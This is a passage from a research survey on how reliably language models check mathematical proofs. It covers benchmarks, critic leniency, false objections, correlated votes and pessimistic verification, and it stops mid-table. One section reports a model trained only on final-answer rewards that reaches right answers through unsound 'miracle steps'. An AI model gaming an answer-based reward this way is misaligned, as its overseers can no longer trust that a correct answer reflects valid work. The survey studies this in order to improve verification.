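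Part of this improvement came from drawing on more people's work. When the researchers allowed for this by taking a majority vote among several first-level critiques, accuracy was 86.6%. The remaining advantage was four percentage points, or about three of the 64 questions. The participants were also choosing answers rather than judging whether particular objections were valid, so the experiment supports DeepSeek's argument only indirectly.

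The AI models in the same study gained much less. On difficult questions from the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was right 34.6% of the time when it critiqued solutions and 35.2% when it reviewed critiques. When both of its inputs were wrong, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time at either stage. These models were small and had no special training as critics, but the result is what one would expect if a reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the critic.

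Reviewing a check can still improve training data. When Rahman and colleagues had their model review and revise its single check of each solution, the PRM trained on the resulting labels gained 1.9 points on ProcessBench. This was about half the gain from their step vote among 16 checks, but the review needed far fewer model calls.

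## Errors that critics miss

ProcessBench is now too easy to show how often strong critics miss errors, so researchers have built harder tests. On two of them, VerifierBench and Hard2Verify, many critics accepted most of the incorrect work as correct.

### University-level proofs

VerifierBench is the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. It contains the 888 model-written proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level, in which Kong and colleagues had experts mark fatal and recoverable errors. The critic receives the problem and the proof but no reference solution, and gives a verdict with reasons. The table shows eight of the 11 models tested.

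| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
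| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a valid proof, but it accepted more than 60% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed far fewer errors but raised far more false objections.

The last column uses the four-level scale from the team's training reward, which gives half credit for a correct rejection with a bad explanation. Grading the explanations as well as the verdicts lowered the average score on invalid proofs from 57.5 to 45.2. Since a bad explanation loses at most half the credit, at least 43% of the correct rejections must have had an incomplete or partly wrong explanation.

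These figures probably overstate how often critics miss serious errors in ordinary proofs. The team kept only proofs on which repeated checks by a 35-billion-parameter model had disagreed, which left out obvious cases. A proof with only a small, fixable slip also counted as invalid. In about a tenth of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, the error was a reference to the wrong earlier step or lemma.

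### Steps in olympiad solutions

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent olympiads, most asking for proofs or other open-ended answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and marked 780 as wrong. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong even if its own logic is sound.

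| Critic | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Wrong solutions flagged | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 10% | 16% | 1% |

The critics differed much more in how many wrong steps they flagged than in how many correct steps they passed. Weak critics called nearly everything correct. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench, but it located the first error in only two of the 158 wrong solutions here, for an F1 of 2.5.

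Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 also improved with longer reasoning. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, did no better than a single check.

This makes sense if most of the checks miss the same error. If each check independently has a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of 15 checks will catch it only 21% of the time, but at least one almost certainly will. Kong and colleagues' rule of rejecting a proof after any single objection would keep such catches, but also more false objections.

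### Plausible errors

Errors that look reasonable are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 other questions. Critics rejected wrong answers less often when stronger models had written them. Pandit and colleagues saw the same pattern. All three of their models most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three.

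*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested the effect of plausibility more directly, using trivia questions. The researchers measured how well Gemma 3 27B, an open model, distinguished right answers from different kinds of wrong ones. The measure, d′, is 0 for guessing and rises with skill. It was 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question, 3.07 for easily recognized wrong answers and 2.57 for the most plausible wrong answers.

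There is less evidence that confident wording hides errors from AI critics. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people an AI's explanation of a moral judgment about a picture. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered by about 39% the odds that a participant reported an error. But this experiment tested people, on a subject where readers have strong opinions. In mathematics, the Qwen team's PRM did comparatively well on the most confident-sounding false statements in PRMBench.

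### Missing steps

A proof can fail because it leaves something out, so it may contain no false sentence for a critic to notice. Pandit and colleagues describe two such errors that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, missed as a critic. One solution showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial. (The polynomials x² and 2x are equal at x = 2, for example, but not everywhere.) Another solution split a problem into cases and left one out.

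Gaps are also common among the errors missed on VerifierBench. Unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments account for 58% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, and 58% of those that Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker critic, accepted. However, Kong and colleagues don't report how common gaps were among all the invalid proofs. If 58% of those proofs also failed because of gaps, these two critics would be no worse at finding gaps than at finding other errors.

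Controlled comparisons come from outside mathematics. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to language questions. The researchers had added two wrong entries to some lists and removed two correct entries from others.

| Critic | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% |

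The largest model restored more of the missing entries partly because it suggested many more additions. It proposed about five unsupported additions for each list that was already complete, while the smaller models proposed about one.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in critics of clinical notes. The best setups detected only 25% to 37% of planted omissions, about the same as physicians in an earlier study who reviewed notes without the source document. In Park and colleagues' study, participants reported an error in 39% of the explanations with an omission and 69% of those with a contradiction. AI models showed the same weakness.

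But omissions are not always the hardest errors to catch. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight kinds of fault in records of AI agents doing clinical work. Critics found missing actions harder to recognize than wrong doses or units, but they did worst on misreported clinical values. A misreported value may look fine by itself, so the critic has to compare it with evidence elsewhere in the record. Many mathematical omissions pose the same difficulty, because the critic has to work out what the proof needed before it can see that something is missing.

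### Solving and checking

A critic may be more likely to miss errors in solutions to problems it cannot solve. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 ProcessBench problems and, separately, find the first error in the benchmark's solutions (*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*). On the MATH problems, GPT-5 correctly labeled 70.5% of solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6% of solutions to problems it had not.

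This gap is weak evidence that being able to solve a problem helps a critic find errors in its solutions. Both models passed most of the correct solutions but located at most 10% of the errors, so their accuracy depended mainly on how many of the solutions were correct. The problems a critic can solve tend to be easier, and easier problems have more correct solutions, so a critic that passed every solution without reading it would also do better on them.

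The study also shows signs of measurement problems. In one example, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake the experts had marked but gave the wrong step number. The study also reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, although Pandit and colleagues cite a score above 96% for GPT-5 Pro on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

Zhou and colleagues found that as problems got harder, critics rejected more correct answers, but there was no clear trend in how many wrong answers they caught. On easy problems, better solvers were hardly more accurate overall as critics. On problems of medium difficulty, critics' accuracy rose steadily with their solving ability, and on the hardest problems it improved only past a certain level of ability.

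Strong solvers can also accept wrong solutions too readily when those solutions resemble their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Better solvers were more accurate critics overall, but they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept a wrong answer that they or a model in the same family had written. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

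Kong and colleagues compared proving and checking on 31 doctoral-level problems. They ranked 11 models twice, once by how well they proved the results and once by how well they judged 91 proofs of the same results. The judging score counted a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Checking measure | Rank correlation with proving ability |
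|---|---|
| Rejecting invalid proofs | 0.784 |
| Accepting valid proofs | −0.492 |
| F1 | 0.214 |

Stronger provers rejected more invalid proofs but tended to reject more valid ones too, so their overall scores were hardly better. With only 11 models, the link between proving ability and rejecting valid proofs could be due to chance. But GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, rejected nearly half of the valid proofs in this comparison, and on the full benchmark almost all of its false objections were to minor or conventional omissions.

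Avoiding a kind of error also seems to be a different skill from noticing it. Few of GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failed proofs contained structural errors such as incomplete arguments, yet such errors made up 22% of those it missed in other proofs. Experiments that train one skill at a time support the distinction. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that a model trained to verify solutions detected errors much better than one trained only to write solutions.

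Pandit and colleagues concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving, because the share of steps that models judged correctly in their own solutions was usually larger than the share they had written correctly. But this standard is easy to meet. A critic that accepts every step already matches the share written correctly, and it exceeds that share if it rejects a single wrong step and accepts the rest.

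### Leniency

A critic may also miss errors because it is reluctant to object. The VerifierBench results make it possible to separate this reluctance from a lack of skill, using the same measure as the trivia experiment:

d′ = z(share of valid proofs accepted) + z(share of invalid proofs rejected)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This gives a d′ of 1.80 − 0.31 = 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.80 + 0.62 = 1.42 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. The two models were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, and differed mainly in how much doubt they needed before objecting. Ten of the 11 models have a d′ between 1.2 and 1.5, including gpt-oss-120b, which could prove far fewer of the results itself.

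The team may have narrowed this range when it chose the proofs, because it removed the cases that were easy for one model to judge. On single steps in Hard2Verify, d′ is about 2.4 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The weakest critics there were both less skilled and more lenient.

Some critics find a flaw but don't penalize it enough. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares human and AI grading of university-level proofs, found that models would identify a fatal error and then give generous partial credit. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that lacked a necessary assumption, and praised its structure.

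Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured this generosity in points. They planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.4 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

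Training can change how strict a grader is. The team trained two Qwen models on artificial solutions with planted errors and explanations of the grades. The smaller model had graded 3.2 points too high on average, and training cut this to 0.3. The larger model had graded 3.4 points too low when it lacked the reference solution and marking scheme, and training nearly removed that bias too. The training data came from the same competitions as the test, so familiar problems may explain part of the improvement.

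These experiments show that training can remove leniency, but not what caused it. A partial clue comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them less useful for filtering their own answers but more useful for filtering answers from other model families. This training therefore does not simply make a critic more lenient toward everything.

### Searching for an error and judging one

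Critics miss some errors because they never look at the right line, though they may recognize the flaw when someone points to it. Nie, Ye and colleagues built OSVerify around this idea in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One model divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and proposes possible errors in each, while still seeing the whole solution. Another model then judges each proposed error several times, and the system rejects the solution if any error seems real and serious enough.

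The table compares OSVerify with a vote of 16 ordinary checks, both using gpt-oss-120b. It shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while falsely rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Putnam100 uses problems from a university competition, and FirstProof-Eval uses research problems.

| Test | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
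| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also did better than voting on FirstProof-Eval when both used the same amount of text, so extra computation does not explain the whole advantage. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test solutions themselves, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high. Even so, OSVerify missed about two in five of the invalid research-level solutions.

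### Newer models

The newest models with VerifierBench results are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies of newer models use other tests, so there is no direct measure of progress. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of flaws in proofs from machine learning papers. In comparisons between a proof that reviewers had found flawed and one they had called correct, the model gave the flawed proof the higher severity rating 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The test included only 30 proofs.

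More elaborate checking procedures have improved results more clearly. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted invalid research-level proofs when asked to check them directly. An agent that strictly checked every deduction found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. On easier proofs written by GPT-4o, *FaithSieve* raised GPT-5.4's rate of exactly correct answers from 72% to 81% by splitting the proofs into small units and adding evidence from formal checks.

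The strongest models now miss errors in research mathematics that specialists also overlook. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with newer commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. In all 11, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and experts confirmed them. The main results survived after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake in a separate paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. Nie and colleagues do not report how many false objections OSVerify raised or how many errors it missed in these reviews.

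## Objections to correct steps

A critic can miss fewer errors by objecting more often, but it will then reject more correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, found that most verifiers built from language models lean toward accepting. Some lean strongly toward rejecting. On one test with artificially corrupted solutions, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

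### How false objections add up

Even a careful critic can reject many long solutions. If it wrongly objects to each correct step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it objects to at least one of n correct steps is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a critic wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it objects to at least one step of a fully correct solution is 18% over 10 steps and 64% over 50. To keep that chance at 5% over 50 steps, the critic could wrongly object to only about one correct step in 1,000.

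The same formula applies to repeated checks of a whole proof. Suppose the checks are independent, and each rejects 5% of correct proofs and misses 50% of wrong ones. The table shows how the results depend on the number of objections needed to reject a proof.

| Rule for rejecting a proof | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 5% | 50% |
| At least 1 of 8 checks objects | 34% | 0.4% |
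| At least 2 of 8 object | 6% | 4% |
| At least 5 of 8 object | Almost none | 64% |

Accepting a proof only if all eight checks pass catches nearly all errors but rejects a third of the correct proofs. A majority vote rejects few correct proofs, but in this example it misses more errors than a single check.

Real checks are not independent, because they can all reject the same unusual but valid step or miss the same subtle error. Suppose 4% of correct proofs contain a step that every check rejects, and each check has about a 1% chance of rejecting any other correct proof. A single check then rejects 5% of correct proofs, and at least one of eight checks rejects 12%, compared with 34% if the checks were independent.

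Kong and colleagues accepted a proof only if their verifier passed it eight times. This rule rejected far fewer correct proofs than it would have if the checks were independent, but it also caught fewer wrong ones. A single check passed 81.4% of correct proofs. Eight independent checks would all have passed only 19% of them, but the actual figure was 79.4%. The eight checks also missed 15% of the wrong proofs, whereas independent checks would have missed almost none.

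Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies. If the errors of every pair of n judges have correlation r, the judges carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which is 1.9 for six judges and r = 0.42. Adding five open models raised the measured figure from 1.9 to 3.8, because their errors overlapped less with those of the leading models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Neither study tested critics of proofs.

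### Pessimistic verification

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, deliberately reject a proof after a single objection. They argue that a critic seldom finds a subtle error, but usually has a sound reason when it does report one, so one objection should outweigh many approvals. They tested three versions of the method:

- The simple version checks the whole proof several times.
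- The vertical version divides the proof into chunks of a few lines. Each check sees the whole proof but looks for errors only in its own chunk.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops after the first round that finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

The progressive version can reject obviously flawed proofs with little computation and read closely only those that remain. The table compares it with a single check and with 12 checks of the whole proof. F1 here depends only on the verdicts, not on whether the error is located.

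| Critic | Method | F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Single check | 78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 whole-proof checks | 87 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three rounds | 85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Single check | 52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 whole-proof checks | 77 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, three rounds | 79 | $0.005 |

The progressive version did about as well as 12 full checks with roughly a fifth to a quarter of the computation. A majority vote hardly improved on a single check.

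Most of the gain came from catching more errors. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level proofs graded by people, the progressive version raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%. But GPT-5-mini also rejected more of the supposedly correct proofs, 15% instead of 8%. Weaker critics generally gained more from the method, but their rejections of correct proofs also rose more.

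The team also used the method to guide a solver. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points alone, 17 when it revised its proofs after simple checks, and 22 with progressive checks. These totals cover only six problems, and on one of them each kind of checking lowered the score from 6 to 4. In tests on other competition problems, revision improved accuracy overall but turned some correct solutions into wrong ones.

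### When the label is wrong

Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the apparent false objections, in which a critic rejected a proof that the benchmark's graders had marked correct. They sorted the objections by what the critic had found.

| Critic | Cases read | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
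| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Of the 50 objections from the three stronger critics, 27 identified a critical error that the graders had overlooked, 15 identified a minor one, and eight were unfounded. By contrast, 18 of the 20 objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B were unfounded.

One of the proofs GPT-5 rejected was for a problem that asks for all functions f from integers to integers such that f(x − f(xy)) = f(x)f(1 − y) for all x and y. The proof shows that, in the remaining case, the smallest positive integer at which f is zero must be 2 or 3. It then considers only functions whose zeros are exactly the multiples of that number, and finds one for each of the two values. It never shows that the zeros must follow this pattern, so it doesn't rule out other functions. A grader who knows the expected list of functions could easily overlook this gap because the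 proof's final list looks complete.

Errors like this limit what a test can say about false objections. Let e be the share of "correct" solutions that actually contain an error, s the share of those errors that the critic catches, and f its true rate of false objections. The test will report:

measured rate = (1 − e) × f + e × s

A perfect critic has f = 0 and s = 1, so its measured rate is e. If 8% of the solutions labeled correct are flawed, a perfect critic has a measured false-objection rate of 8%, while a critic that never objects has a rate of 0%. A critic can therefore lower its measured rate by missing the same errors the graders missed.

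The effect may be large for GPT-5-mini, which rejected 15% of the "correct" proofs. If the 20 cases were typical, that 15% would consist of 7.5% with critical errors, 4.5% with minor errors and 3% with no error. Its true rate of false objections would then be about 3%, or about 8% if objections to minor errors also count as false.

These estimates depend on the team's review of its own method. The reviewers read only proofs that the graders had marked correct, so corrections to the labels could only improve the critics' results. A fuller audit would also look for sound proofs that were marked wrong, since critics get credit for wrongly objecting to them. Because of the labeling problems, the team used GPT-5 to label proofs for a third test, drawn from university-level problems. This avoids the human graders' oversights, but the new labels will be wrong wherever GPT-5 misses an error.

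### A critic in a research contest

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes and revises a proof while another criticizes each version. The critic retains its earlier reviews, but the system replaces it with a fresh critic every three rounds. If a critic that has reviewed earlier rounds accepts the proof, a fresh critic must also accept it.

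The team entered the system in the second round of FirstProof, a contest with ten research problems whose solutions were not public. Expert referees judged six of its solutions correct up to at most minor revisions. The system produced no solution to one of the other problems because of technical failures. Its critic made different kinds of mistakes on different problems:

| Problem | Critic's verdict | Referees' verdict |
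|---|---|---|
| P3 | Rejected the solution at every stage | Correct up to minor revisions |
| P8 | Accepted the solution | Wrong: it relied on a technical claim that the cited works did not prove |
| P10 | The critic with a memory accepted seven versions, but fresh critics rejected all of them | Incomplete |

The system would have withheld a successful solution to P3 if it had submitted only proofs that its critic accepted. On P10, however, the second opinion kept the system from treating an incomplete proof as finished. The critic was therefore not consistently strict or lenient.

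The critic's objections on P3 were less clearly false. Its instructions were to look for any issue that could affect the mathematics, including unclear wording, to accept only a complete and rigorous solution, and to reject any paper that was longer than 12 pages or used the wrong font size. Under these instructions, the critic could reject a solution that needed minor revisions even if all its objections were accurate.

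The P8 error was hard to judge even when a reviewer looked in the right place. When the team later asked GPT-5.5-Pro to review the submission, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It did not recognize that a substantial part of the argument was missing until it saw a human solution.

### Why critics object to correct work

Some objections arise because the critic requires more detail than the author gives. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* failed to verify three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. In one, the author assumed that a group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area assume this by convention, but the general definition does not guarantee it. The checker lacked the convention and did not add the assumption.

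Graders also need rules about how much detail a proof must include. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded model-written proofs, told its judges to accept any proof that would earn at least five of seven points. A proof could skip a step that follows with little reasoning, but judges had to reject it if it left out a long algebraic calculation, even if it described the method. Huang and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it earned all seven points. A critic that rejects a six-point proof is therefore raising a false objection by the *Open Proof Corpus* standard but catching an error by Huang and colleagues' standard.

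*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader called ProofGrader sometimes treated a long chain of later steps as unproven because of a mislabeled point or a missing trivial step. Human graders would have given much of the same work partial credit.

ProofGrader also penalized abandoned attempts. Some correct proofs got scores near zero because the solver had first tried a wrong approach, while human graders judged only the final argument. In the functional-equation proof above, for example, the solver tries to check one of its answers, reaches −1 = 0, discards the check as faulty and checks the answer another way. The contradiction is not an error in the final argument, but a false statement made along the way would still count as an error under the strict first-error rule of Yeadon and colleagues.

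Accepting proofs with missing steps can be a bigger problem than objecting to correct ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 cases in which a proof verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong in 13 of them. It accepted a proof that left out an important step in ten cases and rejected a proof it should have accepted in the other three. Two of those three proofs reused a similar argument several times without repeating all the details.

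Prompts can encourage false objections by implying that there is an error to find. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a small Qwen model to criticize another model's solutions during training, and tells it, correctly, that the final answer is wrong. This could still push the critic to blame a correct step when it cannot find the real error. In a separate test on unfinished solutions, the researchers asked the same critic to find "genuine errors" and allowed it to answer that there were none. Another model judged that between 19% and 27% of the reported errors were not errors. The test had no neutral prompt for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

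Training data can have a similar effect. Earlier experiments showed that a critic trained mostly on wrong solutions may learn to reject by default. But *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even wrong solutions contain many correct steps before the first error, and argues that this teaches PRMs to give plausible wrong steps high scores. In PRM800K, most labeled steps are correct but most solutions are wrong, so the same data could make a PRM too lenient about steps and a critic of whole solutions too strict.

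### Reducing false objections

One remedy is to tell the critic what not to flag. The Qwen critic's prompt rules out flagging abandoned attempts, unnecessary detours and harmless sloppy notation, and states that reporting a wrong location is worse than reporting none. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells a grader not to require that a proof use the same order, lemmas or technique as a reference solution. Neither study isolates the effect of these instructions.

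The review by Huang and colleagues suggests that critics don't always follow such instructions. They told critics to accept a proof if its only problems were minor and easy to fix, yet 15 of the 50 objections from the stronger models concerned minor errors. GPT-5 made nine of these and Gemini 3 Pro Preview made none, so some models may follow the instruction better than others. We can't tell how many minor objections the instruction prevented without testing the same models on a prompt that lacks it.

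A stricter remedy is to require evidence for each objection. In *Strict Step-Level Verification*, the checker tries to write out every step in more detail and marks each one open, verified or flawed. It may mark a step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It must then reconsider whether the fault is real or only a quibble about wording or convention. If it merely fails to justify a step, the step stays open.

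An ordinary check of the whole proof missed two of the ten invalid proofs in the test, while this checker missed none. But it rejected a proof if it made no progress on the open steps after five further attempts. The three valid proofs it failed to verify count as rejections, even though failing to verify a proof is different from finding a flaw in it. Reporting the two outcomes separately would avoid calling a proof wrong when the checker just doesn't know a convention.

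Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that handles conventions in another way. The system rewrites a solver's answer as small steps, has language models judge them, and then certifies the answer or declines to. If a judge rejects a step because of an unstated convention, the system can add the convention to the record as an assumption and accept the step. A separate "pedantry filter" can overrule trivial objections. In a sample proof that there are infinitely many primes, a judge rejected a step for shortening the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H", and the filter overruled the objection.

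On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the system's strongest version certified 54 answers without extra assumptions. Recording conventions as assumptions let it certify another 51, nearly doubling the total. The final answer was right in 96% of the first group and 78% of the second. The groups contain different questions, so the added assumptions may not have caused the difference.

Letting the system decline made its certified answers more accurate, but it also removed many correct ones. The table compares the solver's first answers with the certified answers in 300 attempts on each test. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, most of which the solver already answered correctly.

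| | Right first answers | Right certified answers | Wrong first answers | Wrong certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 169 | 92 | 131 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 290 | 256 | 10 | 4 |

On GPQA, accuracy among the answers given rose from 56.3% to 87.6%, but the system answered in only 35% of attempts. On MATH-500, it lost at least 34 right answers while reducing the number of wrong ones by six. That trade makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one.

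Many answers were missing for reasons other than false objections. On GPQA, 112 of the 300 attempts ended in technical failures. In a separate run of 100 problems with a smaller model, 88 finished without such a failure, but in 52 of those the system could not put the proof into the required form, so no judge saw it. A simpler rule worked about as well as the judges. When the solver tried each GPQA question eight times and answered only if all eight attempts agreed, it was right 82.9% of the time, also at 35% coverage. The sample was too small to show whether the judges did better.

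The wording of the judges' prompts also affected the results. Accuracy among certified answers was 65% and 68% with two alternative prompts, compared with 75% for the standard version of the same system, although the uncertainty was large. Kong and colleagues reduced false objections more clearly by adding repaired proofs to their verifier's training data.

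## How a known answer changes what critics find

A critic given the right answer to a problem can reject any solution with a different answer without reading the steps. This shortcut fails when a solution reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found wrong reasoning in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest problems. The rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions.

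### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give an example. Each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The solver mistook each of the three operations for a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any two rounds return a point to where it was.

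The team trained a small Qwen model with rewards for final answers only. Annotators read four of the model's solutions to each of about 170 problems and sorted the faults in solutions with correct answers into six types.

| Type of fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ignores a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Reaches the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Generalizes from a few tested cases | 21 |
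| Produces the right result with no valid derivation (a "miracle step") | 21 |
| Relies on an unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

The team tested whether the model could reach these answers without reasoning by making it write only a final answer and examining its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some answers during training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

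Stronger models also produced unsound solutions with right answers. The rate was 4 in 29 for GPT-5, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 in 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the team selected 32 questions on which every right answer from the small model was unsound. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so short that annotators had trouble judging the reasoning.

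Process reward models (PRMs) trained on rollouts are especially likely to miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer, because their training labels depend on whether rollouts reach that answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain an error, and Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team tested PRMs on them separately. Averaged over the three harder datasets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located 10% of all first errors but only 5% of those in solutions with the right answer. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels located nearly the same share of each, 38% and 37%.

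### Eight critics without the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon and colleagues directly tested how knowing the answer affects a critic. They selected 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that needed several steps of reasoning and had a single exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions.

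Each solution has two labels, one for whether the final answer is right and one for the first false step. Physicists labeled 174 solutions, and two AI models debated and then labeled all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of the solutions both labeled, and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% for random choices.

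Under the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. Eight critics first judged the solutions "blind", without the reference answer.

| Critic | Flawed solutions flagged (sensitivity) | Sound solutions passed (specificity) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
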